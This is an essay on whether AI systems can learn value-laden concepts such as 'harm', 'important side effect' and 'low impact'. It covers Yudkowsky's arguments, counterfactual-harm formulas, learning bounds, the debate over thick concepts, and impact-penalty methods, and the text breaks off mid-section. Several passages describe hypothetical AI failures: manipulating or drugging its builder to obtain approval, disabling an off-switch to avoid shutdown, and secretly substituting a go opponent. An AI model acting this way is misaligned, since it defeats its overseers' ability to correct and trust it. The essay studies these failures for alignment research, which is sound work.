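# Value-laden concepts: can an AI learn "harm" or "low impact" without learning human values?

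## What does it mean to say that "harm" depends on human values?

AI alignment research tries to get artificial intelligence systems to do what people intend. Much of this work begins with instructions that sound simple, such as "cure this disease without harming anyone" or "avoid bad side effects". To follow them, a machine needs a way to tell which events count as harm and which side effects count as bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's earliest writers, argues that this is harder than it looks because the boundaries of these concepts, which he calls value-laden, depend on what people want.

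*Value-laden*, an entry in Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, defines a category as value-laden when it "passes through human goals and desires", so that an agent could not reliably work out what belongs in it without a lot of complicated information about those goals and desires. Arbital's *By Editor* index lists the entry under Yudkowsky's name. The entry is undated, but it was probably written after its parent entry, Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (9 March 2016), in which the link for "value-laden" is blank. Philosophers of science use the term differently, to describe the choices scientists make in their research, and Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* separates four senses of that usage.

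The definition relies on a distinction that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Statements about what is the case do not, by themselves, imply statements about what ought to be the case. Suppose a barber gives two customers the same haircut, and only one of them asked for it. A complete physical description of the two heads will not reveal which customer has a complaint, because that depends on what each of them wanted. What a customer wants is also a fact, and a machine could learn it by asking or watching. But even a machine that knew this would need some further reason to let the customer's wants decide what it calls harm.

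Economists and AI researchers often represent wants with a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is by some agent's standards. Real people probably don't have utility functions, and the Arbital entry supposes that they do only for the sake of argument. The device is useful because two agents can agree on every fact and still have different utility functions. In *Humean degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for any point where a label or quantity depends on the choice of utility function.

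These points matter for AI because greater intelligence would not obviously settle them. As Yudkowsky observes, an AI that keeps improving itself will eventually master general relativity, and any concept whose boundary depends on general relativity will then look simple to it. But learning more need not change its preferences. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because by his present standards the result would be terrible. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has the same kind of reason to keep that goal, and neither is making a mistake that further learning would expose.

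### Putting "harm" into a formula

Harm is a good test of all this, because philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define it exactly. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account: an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into mathematics. An agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and outcome $y$ follows. The harm is

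$$h = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, used as the baseline, and $U$ is the affected person's utility function. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced, the formula measures how much better off the person would have been. The "max" sets this amount to zero if she would have been worse off. The formula then averages these amounts, weighting each by how likely its outcome was, given what actually happened.

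Whether a drug harmed a patient can depend on the baseline chosen and on how outcomes are valued, even when the drug's physical effects are the same. Suppose a patient scores 0.6 on a health scale after taking a drug and would certainly have scored 0.8 untreated. If the score is taken as the patient's utility and the baseline is no treatment, the harm is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the baseline is instead standard care, which would have left the patient at 0.5, the difference is negative and the harm is zero. The harm is also zero against the untreated baseline if outcomes are judged by the patient's own ranking and the patient prefers the treated outcome. That could happen if the drug caused fatigue, which the scale weights heavily, but ended a pain that the patient hated and the scale barely counts.

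The probability of what would have happened otherwise is a purely factual part of the formula, but it is hard to determine. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two drugs for it. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. Survival is 80% with either drug, so a program given only survival rates can't tell them apart. But half of the people the risky drug kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the mild drug's is zero. Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer the mild drug.

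The causal model finds a moral difference that the statistics don't show, but this result depends on using "no treatment" as the baseline. Suppose instead that the risky drug is standard care and that the two drugs work independently of each other. One patient in five dies on the mild drug, and the risky drug would have saved 80% of those, so the mild drug now has an expected harm of 0.16. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this choice of baseline, and suggest a placebo as the natural comparison for a medicine's harm and a standard clinical policy for the harm of negligence. These conventions are sensible, but they follow from what people want to use the word "harm" for in each setting.

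An agent that acts on the number also needs a value for $\lambda$, which expresses how averse it is to causing harm. The paper proposes subtracting $\lambda h$ from utility, but causal modelling can't determine $\lambda$ either. The agent is indifferent between the two drugs if $\lambda = 0$ and picks the mild one if $\lambda$ is positive.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the evaluative part more explicit. It responds to cases where simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, moments before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so comparing the two outcomes shows no harm, and almost nobody believes that. The paper starts with a stricter account of causation, which allows certain facts to be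 held fixed when asking what would have happened. If we hold fixed that the rebels never got to attack, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths. (Richens and colleagues use a path-dependent version of their measure for more complicated situations.) An event then counts as harmful, roughly, when it causes the person's utility to fall below a default level.

Beckers and colleagues leave the default level to context and expect people to disagree about it, which they regard as a strength of the definition. In one of their cases, a hospital uses a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient with such a tumour dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that a human reader would probably have saved this patient. The family says the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies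 that the system was the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. On this analysis, whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life is the same sort of dispute. I think the hospital case illustrates Yudkowsky's point especially clearly, because the parties agree on the facts that matter and disagree about whether to call the outcome harm.

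Some philosophers are more pessimistic. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with more coherent notions. Even if the formal definitions succeed, they establish less than Yudkowsky's definition requires. They show that harm depends on a utility function and a baseline, but not that either has to be complicated. In the two-drug example, the patients care only about survival, so the utility function simply assigns one to living and zero to dying. Whether the values behind everyday uses of "harm" are too complicated to learn from examples is a separate question.

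### "Reasonable" and "good enough"

The word "reasonable" depends on values less obviously, because it can seem to mean "usual". If a reasonable delay in answering a letter were simply the usual delay, a machine could compute it from records. But people also call common practices unreasonable, as when every landlord in a town takes two months to mend a boiler, which suggests that they are also considering how long the repair ought to take. In experiments, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that people's judgments of what is reasonable tend to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. If this is right, a machine would need to know what people regard as ideal as well as having records of what they do.

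Yudkowsky makes a related point about "adequate". A computer simulation of someone's brain can't match the original exactly, since brains are almost certainly chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow. So one asks for a simulation that is good enough, for example one that doesn't develop epilepsy or gradually become psychopathic. On Arbital, Yudkowsky analyses "good enough" as meaning that relying on the simulated brain instead of the biological one loses almost no expected value. Somebody therefore has to decide which deviations matter, even though "adequate" sounds like an engineering tolerance.

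### Concepts for predicting and concepts for choosing

Yudkowsky had worked out the idea by 2008 under the name "unnatural categories", with poisons as the main example. He argued that whether a substance counts as poisonous depends partly on what people value, even though it seems an ordinary empirical question that could be settled by giving the substance to someone and seeing what happens. One poison might destroy a kidney, while another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough to keep the body breathing as long as a hospital provides nutrition. Most people would call the first dangerous and the second fatal, although both destroy an organ and leave the body alive. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people care far more about the brain and apply the word "fatal" accordingly.

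The example does not depend purely on values. Losing most of one's brain also changes nearly everything an observer could predict about a person, from speech to movement, so someone with no stake in the matter might still put the two poisons in different classes. The case of Terri Schiavo is harder to explain without values. Schiavo was a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose family fought for years in court over whether to remove her feeding tube; she died in 2005, after it was removed. A DNA test would have shown that she was human, and she would not have answered an arithmetic question. Neither result settles whether she was still a person in the sense that makes killing a person murder, unless people first agree on which facts are relevant. The dispute also involved factual questions about her condition and what she would have wanted. Asking what she would have wanted is, in effect,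 asking for her own utility function.

People use some concepts to predict and others to choose. If purple, egg-shaped objects nearly always turn out to be flexible, a word for them is useful, and anyone who draws the boundary badly will find out by making wrong predictions. A concept such as "fatal" also helps people choose, because it groups outcomes they want to avoid. Someone who draws its boundary elsewhere may predict every event correctly and still aim for outcomes that others dread. People use many words for both purposes. In an example from the Arbital entry, two toxicologists can agree on everything vodka does to the liver while only one of them calls it a poison.

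### Three claims that people run together

Yudkowsky argues that "bad impact" and "important impact" depend on human values. To cure cancer without important side effects, an AI must know which of the many changes in a patient's body are important, and that depends on what people care about. Yudkowsky is more hopeful about impact in general, which "might have a simple, central core" that an AI could learn from a factual model of the world. If it does, an AI could keep all its side effects small and ask a person about the rest, without first learning which ones people mind.

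A stronger claim is that impact is also value-laden, so even "change as little as possible" has no usable meaning until someone says which changes count. This claim comes mainly from later critics of impact measures, which are formulas for scoring how much an agent changes the world. Someone can accept everything above about harm and still reject this claim.

Another, stronger belief is that learning any value-laden concept is as hard as learning all human values. The definition doesn't imply this. Learning a concept may require a good deal of information about what people want, but still only a small part of all such information. For example, a dosing program needs information about how patients weigh pain against fatigue, but not about their views on inheritance or art. The belief also doesn't follow from the related thesis in Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* that an AI able to do the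 right things would have to contain a large amount of data about values. That thesis concerns an AI that its makers must complete in advance, "without further looking at humans".

People still disagree about the case where an AI can keep observing humans. In the comments on Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that such degrees of freedom won't fix themselves, but thinks it more promising to build a system that defers to human judgments than to work out the right settings beforehand. Yudkowsky answers that this may only move the unsolved problem into whatever part of the system models the humans. That model could learn a compact rule that roughly fits people's judgments, predict their approval well throughout training, and then fail on a strange case its builders never considered.

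## Why might facts and labelled examples not be enough to learn such a concept?

Yudkowsky's worry about a compact rule that fits people's judgments and then fails on a strange case comes from a longer argument. Most of it appears in the Arbital entry on value-laden concepts, and it has five steps:

1. An agent could have any of a vast number of utility functions without being wrong about a single fact.
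2. Different utility functions make different features of the world important.
3. Knowing the facts, however completely, does not select one utility function as the one to use.
4. So a full description of what counts as "important" may have to be long, even in a language that already has words for all the relevant facts.
5. So a learner that prefers simple rules may find one that fits every training case and still goes wrong on new cases.

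In the entry's main example, a cancer cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which Arbital treats as probably not very important. If the cure instead raises serotonin by 5%, and this significantly changes the patient's emotional state, most people would call the effect important. A machine with an excellent model of human biology could predict both changes and the effect on mood, but nothing in the model would mark mood as what matters. A creature that cared about thyroid hormone but not moods could understand biology just as well and rank the two changes the other way round.

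We could define a variable as important if changing it changes expected utility. That definition is precise, but the machine can't use it until someone supplies the utility function.

The fourth step follows from the first three only if people care about many different things with no simple factual description in common. Many utility functions are short, such as "count the paperclips". If people cared only about pleasure, a machine that understood the brain might need just a sentence to find the important variables. The argument also depends on the language of the description. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description that fully specifies something in a given language, so "important side effect" would have a short description in a language with a word for "what people care about". Yudkowsky's claim concerns a machine whose language can describe only how the world is.

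Ignoring every small change is a risky way to avoid this problem, because small changes can add up. In Arbital's *Faithful simulation* (2016), Yudkowsky considers a rule for an "adequate" brain simulation that dismisses any error in a simulated neuron smaller than the random disturbances caused by heat. Suppose a simulation has a million synapses, and each releases one unit too much or too little serotonin. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, leaving a total error of around a thousand units. If every synapse releases one unit too much, the total error is a million units. A test that looks at each synapse separately gives both simulations the same score, though the second might have turned a gentle person into a psychopath. The test could also check totals, but a brain has an enormous number of them, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

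### How much information is missing?

A toy calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a treatment can affect 1,000 variables, people care about exactly 50 of them, and no shorter rule picks out the 50. The number of possible sets, and the information needed to name one, are

$$\binom{1000}{50} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{84}, \qquad \log_2 \binom{1000}{50} \approx 282 \text{ bits}$$

By contrast, "all 1,000 variables" takes only a few words to describe. Arbital makes the same point with a library that holds every possible book. That library contains less information than one with a single book, because the phrase "every possible book" describes it completely.

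But 282 bits is only about 35 bytes, less than a short text message. Real human concerns would take far more, but a modern computer could still store them easily. The difficulty is getting the right information into the machine.

Suppose the machine has to learn the set from labelled cases. Each case is a patient in whom some variables have changed, and the label states whether anything important changed. A rule that is wrong about more than 1% of patients has less than a 99% chance of agreeing with any one label, so its chance of agreeing with $m$ randomly chosen labels is below $0.99^m$. With enough cases, all the bad rules will probably have failed somewhere. The standard bound for a finite set of candidate rules $H$ is

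$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right) = \frac{195.7 + 4.6}{0.01} \approx 20{,}000$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate we will tolerate (here 1%) and $\delta$ is the chance we will accept of ending up with a worse rule (also 1%). Twenty thousand cases is a modest dataset by the standards of machine learning, and the true requirement could be lower, since the bound covers the worst case. Someone who could go down the list of variables with the machine would need to give only 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

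The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Suppose one of the 50 important variables changes in only one in a million patients in the population the training cases are drawn from. The 20,000 training cases will almost certainly include no such patient. A rule that omits this variable will make hardly any mistakes in that population, so it is excellent by the bound's standard. But if a new drug changes the variable in everyone who takes it, the rule will classify the drug as harmless for every patient in whom no other important variable changes. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it later meets. A powerful AI could cause such a shift itself by inventing new drugs.

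### Frozen brains and tiny paperclips

Even in arithmetic, labelled examples can fit more than one concept. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a learner hears that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to some category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "prime numbers from 3 to 19". The three rules classify 9 and 21 differently, and the labels give no reason to prefer one rule over the others.

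Yudkowsky gives the example of programmers teaching an AI the category "person". They teach it that rocks and shoes are not people, that cats are not people though people sometimes value them, and that Alice, Bob and Carol are people and it should not kill them. They tell it to ask if a question comes up about chimpanzees, dolphins or the AI itself. Nobody thinks to mention a cryonically suspended brain, which is preserved at very low temperature in the hope of reviving its owner. On many simple measures, this brain is more like a rock than like Alice. A rule such as "people can hold a conversation" fits all the definite labels but excludes the brain.

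Yudkowsky thinks that anyone trying to avoid harm to thinking beings has to presume the brain is a person until shown otherwise. Many people would disagree, and some would be willing to bury it. But they would argue about whether revival is possible, or about what we owe to someone who might wake up, and the machine's rule takes no account of either question. The training cases didn't involve these questions because nobody needs them to tell Alice from a shoe. The instruction to ask about doubtful cases may not help either, because the machine would ask only when its classification is uncertain, and a simple rule might classify the brain as a non-person with great confidence.

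A more cautious learner could include only things that closely resemble its positive examples. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom from a set of training burritos. If the machine stays close to those examples, it has a good chance of leaving out botulinum toxin even though nobody has told it about the toxin. With "person", however, a narrow boundary around Alice, Bob and Carol excludes the frozen brain and perhaps many living people. A narrow concept of "things you may destroy", starting from the rocks and shoes, would be safer. That seems a real improvement, but it depends on the programmers knowing that destroying a person is much worse than sparing a rock, which is a small but very useful piece of information about values.

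The same problem can arise with a concept that has no moral content. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined someone who wants the universe full of paperclips and trains an AI on examples of paperclips and near misses, such as staples and glue sticks. The AI sorts further test objects correctly, so the builder makes "paperclip" its goal. Much later, the AI thinks of making paperclip shapes out of a few molecules each and starts filling the universe with them. The builder never considered size, but would have agonised over the question if it had come up and decided that these were not real paperclips. An office worker could test a doubtful paperclip by trying to hold paper together with it, but that test does not settle which objects are worth having for someone who values paperclips for their own sake.

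Yudkowsky argues that the obvious fix, asking the builder "is this a paperclip?" and seeing if they say yes, fails to settle the matter because "ask", "the builder" and "say yes" then need boundaries of their own. Does it count as asking if the AI drugs the builder first, or phrases the question so that only one answer is likely? If the AI identifies the builder by a DNA sequence and some brain scans, it might accept the answers of simulated beings that match the description but want something else.

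Asking people can still help. In a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) distinguishes hoping that an AI will extend "burrito" as intended from defining a burrito as whatever some identifying process would accept. If people can run the process, the AI has to predict its results rather than guess what anyone had in mind. The AI can still make mistakes, but people can catch some of them by running the process. How much this helps depends on when they run it. People can correct the AI if it asks before making each new kind of burrito, but not once it has filled the universe with molecular paperclips. In the exchange about deferring to humans, Yudkowsky was worried about failures that kill people before anyone notices an error, while Christiano was not assuming a superintelligent system and felt just as good about the approach for the machine learning of the time.

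### Asking for fewer side effects of any kind

Yudkowsky hopes an AI could keep all side effects small and ask a human operator about the rest, so that it wouldn't have to draw the difficult boundary. The category "any side effect" might be far simpler because it includes everything people care about as well as much that they don't. In the toy example, the instruction shrinks from 282 bits to "all 1,000". Brain simulations could be handled similarly, by preserving a range of properties wide enough that psychosis would show up among them and accepting some false alarms. A commenter on Arbital suggests that if a reasonably smart checker can't detect any expected difference in how small columns of neurons behave, the whole simulation may well be faithful.

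The operator now supplies the missing information, but only about changes that come up. This helps considerably under distribution shift, because the operator can judge the new drug when it appears instead of having to anticipate it years earlier.

Reporting or minimising changes to all 1,000 variables also has drawbacks. If a treatment unavoidably changes 200 of them, and important variables are no more likely than others to change, about 10 of the changes will matter, and the operator will have to find them among the other 190. A report that serotonin will rise by 5% is little use to someone who does not know how that affects mood. A machine that minimises all changes may also reject the best cure because it changes many harmless variables, and choose a worse one that changes few. Both approaches will also miss effects on the patient's mood if the list does not include mood in any form.

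Minimising side effects also means comparing different kinds of change, such as a hormone shift and a scar, and it isn't obvious that anyone can do that without consulting human values.

### Could an outsider learn "chaste"?

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. They call concepts such as "cruel", "chaste" and "courageous" thick, because each both describes and evaluates. In 1981 John McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn to apply a thick concept without understanding its evaluative point. He was arguing against philosophers such as R. M. Hare, who held that a descriptive part of the meaning determines what the word applies to, while the evaluation is an attitude that speakers add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reduces McDowell's argument to two premises. The first is that if Hare's view is right about "chaste", someone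 with no grasp of a community's sexual morals could still learn which new cases its members would call chaste. The second is that no such outsider could do this, from which it follows that Hare's view is wrong.

Croom defends McDowell in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* with an example about courage. Courageous acts often show strength and determination in the face of conflict, but so does slapping every crying baby in a hospital room in order to read in peace. We could exclude this case by requiring a worthy aim, but "worthy" brings evaluation back into the description. Hare thought that someone who doesn't share the values behind a concept could still apply it by noticing similarities between old cases and new ones. McDowell's supporters answer that the similarities are themselves evaluative, so such a person would not see them.

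In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a different reply. They begin with how new facts change moral verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. If we later learn that many more people died as a result, we change them back. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains how they apply this to learning. People meet only finitely many examples of a concept, yet they go on to classify new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the cases share a pattern that people have picked up. The pattern might be enormously complex, and it might be a list of alternatives, so that every game has the first feature, the second or the third.

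Tsu is not convinced, partly because nobody has produced such a pattern even for "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that people learn what typical birds are like, and not necessarily anything that all birds share. I think both objections matter less for machines than for the philosophers' dispute, since a program could store typical examples and compare new cases with them.

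An AI given facts and labelled examples would still need some way of telling which similarities count. In an example of Tsu's, an elderly person puts on colourful costumes and dances in front of aged parents, and a Chinese observer recognises this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, see what they had in common, and still have no idea why the concept applied.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's evidence is that human beings learn these concepts from finitely many cases. This shows less about a learner unlike us, because human beings bring a great deal to the task. Suppose a child's needs and feelings already supplied 250 of the 282 bits in the toy example. The same bound would then give a figure of about 2,700 cases instead of 20,000. The child would also tend to extend the concept as other people do where the cases gave no guidance. A machine without those tendencies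 could see the same examples and learn a different pattern that fitted them equally well.

McDowell's argument doesn't show that the machine must fail, though. As Tsu points out, McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern at the descriptive level, so there could still be one. An outsider also doesn't have to adopt the insiders' values. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, thought an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of a concept like "chaste". A machine might do something similar by modelling people who care about chastity.

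The problem is also probably not unique to values. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that "painful", which is not an evaluative term, may be just as hard to specify without using the word or an understanding of it. Even "mass" needs extending when someone learns that the world obeys special relativity (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). Experiments can expose a bad extension of "mass", but they help much less with "chaste", unless the machine is trying to predict what people who use the word will say.

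Yudkowsky claims less than McDowell does. The reply from Jackson, Pettit and Smith doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's argument, because he can accept that a pattern exists, such as the one the 282 bits describe. His argument requires only that a learner without human inclinations might settle on a different pattern. How likely that is depends on the learner and what it has learned from. A machine trained on millions of pages by people who use these words would not be quite the outsider McDowell had in mind.

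## Can "low impact" be defined without human values?

Arbital's entry on low impact sets out the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, but it also describes a task that may bring human values back in. Someone tells an AI to paint every car pink. With ordinary paint, the owners gasp when they see their cars. With self-replicating pink nanomachines, the owners still gasp, but the machines also keep multiplying and eat some bystanders. Both the gasping and the multiplying follow from the finished task, but we want the AI to allow only the gasping. If they differ only in that people accept one and not the other, the AI needs a boundary based on human values, which low impact was supposed to avoid.

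The entry suggests distinguishing the typical consequences of a task from the atypical ones, which doesn't require human values. Most ways of turning a car pink lead people to notice the change, and few lead to runaway machinery, so an AI might treat the typical consequences of its task as acceptable. This works less well for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because we would want it to prevent a release of radioactivity even if a typical shutdown let some out.

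Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea the general form that most later work has used:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ scores success at the task, $R$ is a penalty for changing the world, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. The task score $u$ is bounded so that an enormous success can't make up for an enormous impact. The baseline for $R$ is a world in which the AI was never turned on.

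The penalty for impact, $R$, is hard to define because every action changes everything in its future a little. "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" notes that it matters little if the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would have been. The goal is therefore "no important impact", and Yudkowsky counts "important" as value-laden. One of the paper's proposals avoids listing what is important. It describes the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty grows if switching on the AI makes any combination of their values much more or less probable. The quantities don't have to be important themselves, because the idea is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. But somebody still has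 to choose them and leave out the positions of atoms.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the situations an agent can no longer bring about. The calculation starts with the reachability of one state of the world, $y$, from another, $x$:

$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

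$N_\pi$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The next step compares the actual state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, such as the one that would have come about if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\{0,\; \rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y)\}$$

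The formula calculates how much reachability each possible state has lost, counting any gain as zero, and averages the results. The agent's reward falls by $\beta$ times this average. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, all reachable, and the vase is intact in 40 of them. Breaking the vase makes those 40 states unreachable, so with $\gamma = 1$ it lowers the reward by $0.4\beta$, while walking around the vase doesn't lower it at all. The agent gets this penalty even though nobody has told it anything about vases.

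Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small grid worlds. In one, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, and a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box aside, and the agent can still move it afterwards. On a scale where the corner route scores 0 and the longer route scores 1, an ordinary agent averaged 0 over 20 runs. An agent penalized for being unable to return to the baseline state also averaged 0, because either push makes a return impossible and incurs the maximum penalty. An agent using relative reachability averaged close to 1.

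The choice of $\beta$ in this experiment did depend on values. For each penalty and each grid world, the researchers tried eight settings and kept the one with the best average performance, measured by a score that represented the designer's true preferences and that the agent never saw. This is reasonable in a proof of concept, but a designer who had such a score for the real world could give it directly to the agent.

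### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from that goal if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself to the goal. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

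$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

In a small example from Turner, an agent can knock over a bucket and paint the floor, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being outside it. Painting the floor rules out only the unpainted floor, so the agent loses 1/4 of the goals. Entering the closet rules out both painting the floor and being outside, so the agent loses 1/2 of them. These fractions would be the same however much people valued the floor.

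The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent whose operators are about to shut it down could disable the off-switch to preserve its ability to act, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

The main experiment used five grid worlds, with a reward of 1 for the task and a hidden deduction of 2 for a particular side effect. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The auxiliary goals were 30 random functions that gave each state a number between 0 and 1. An agent that planned with a penalty based on these goals achieved the best outcome in all five worlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five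 if it used their baseline and two-way penalty. A version of their method that learned by trial and error, without a model of the environment, failed the off-switch test.

Five random goals were enough. The researchers concluded that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve many others, including the correct goal that the designers failed to specify. If that holds in general, a designer could protect much of what people value without knowing what it is.

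In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network that compressed each scene into one number. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. It caused three quarters as many in another task, and 63% as many in a third task, where it also earned less reward. The researchers counted disturbance to green cells as side effects because they had decided that those cells mattered, although they never told the agent.

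A penalty of this kind would probably separate the two pink-car outcomes. Startling the owners leaves almost every goal as attainable as before, while nanomachines that keep multiplying use up materials that nearly any goal requires. The main objections concern cases where the size of a change doesn't match its importance.

### A yellow light and a nuclear war

Stuart Armstrong, the first author of the 2015 paper, came to think that his own and other people's attempts to define low impact shared a flaw, because no action has a low impact for every utility function. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and its makers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Of those two, only the yellow light sounds low-impact. But a utility function could give 100 points if the room has no yellow light for an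 hour, and an astronomically large negative number if it does. By this standard the war is the low-impact option. Anyone can construct a similar function against any other action. Armstrong agrees that the yellow-light function is stupid, but argues that somebody has to rule it out, which takes a judgement about which utility functions are reasonable.

Turner replied that his measure concerns huge effects on attainable utility, which are different from huge effects on utility. An agent that has turned on a yellow light can usually turn it off again and keep the next hour free of yellow light, but a nuclear war would change the agent's ability to achieve almost anything.

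How well this reply works depends on how the formula represents a goal. One critic described an agent playing go online against a friend. The agent secretly replaces the friend with a simple program and leaves the friend's name on the screen. It can no longer beat the friend in the ordinary sense, but it is just as able to achieve a goal defined by what appears on the screen from then on. Turner first answered that such a goal had never depended on who the opponent was, and later said he would revise the formula to handle the example.

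Armstrong also asks why a low-impact agent should preserve a vase and not the convection currents in the room. The question does not come up in a grid world, because the designer has included the vase and left out the air. If the list of states included every arrangement of air molecules, differences in the air would dominate an average over those states. Random auxiliary goals have the same weakness, because their randomness depends on a description of the world that somebody chose.

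### Can a measure be safe, useful and value-agnostic?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more general doubt in discussions with Turner. He thinks no impact measure can meet three conditions at once: it uses no information about human values, it prevents every catastrophic plan, and it leaves the AI able to do useful things. Suppose an AI's utility can't exceed 1 and doing nothing gives it 0. A penalty of 2 on every action except doing nothing would meet the first two conditions, but the AI would never act, because acting would give it at most 1 − 2 = −1.

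This example explains why usefulness has to be one of the conditions, but it does not show that the three conflict. Shah said he had not proved the claim, or even given an argument strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. He believes it because impact and values seem quite different to him. He points out that people might have cared enormously that no machine ever beat them at go. Building AlphaGo, the program that did beat them, would then have been a catastrophe, even though it changed very little else.

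Turner answered that nobody had yet produced a terrible scenario with low objective impact, and that he didn't see how anyone could falsify Shah's criticism. By objective impact he means changes that matter to agents with almost any goals. An asteroid strike, for example, matters to everyone on the planet it hits. If every pebble on a planet turned to obsidian, only robots that value pebbles would mind. For those robots, though, the change would be a terrible scenario with low objective impact, the kind Turner asks for. His answer therefore depends on the claim that the outcomes humans most need to prevent would also matter to agents with almost any other goals.

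That is plausible for an AI that seizes power or kills everyone. Another participant in the discussion doubted that it covers slower disasters, in which change accelerates, people have to rely on AI to accomplish anything, and gradually lose the ability to choose their future. It is hard to see why such a disaster would involve more objective impact than the uses of AI that people intend.

Shah also questioned whether Turner's measure ignored values. The measure penalises changes in the chance of shutdown, so the agent has a reason to avoid anything that would make people switch it off. Turner expected this to give the agent a limited awareness of what people want. Shah responded that the more the measure relies on this awareness, the less value-agnostic it is. Turner replied that the measure still required no value learning as an input.

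### Choices hidden in baselines and measures

By 2021 Krakovna agreed with Shah, telling the podcast AXRP that a measure probably couldn't be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned another of Armstrong's cases, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people may mind if it is special water that someone needed. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example. She also didn't think a measure had to be value-agnostic, and her 2018 paper had already suggested weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

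Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined how value judgements enter an impact measure through its design. The baseline ought to be safe, but if a car on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash. Somebody has to specify a better default and decide that it is safe.

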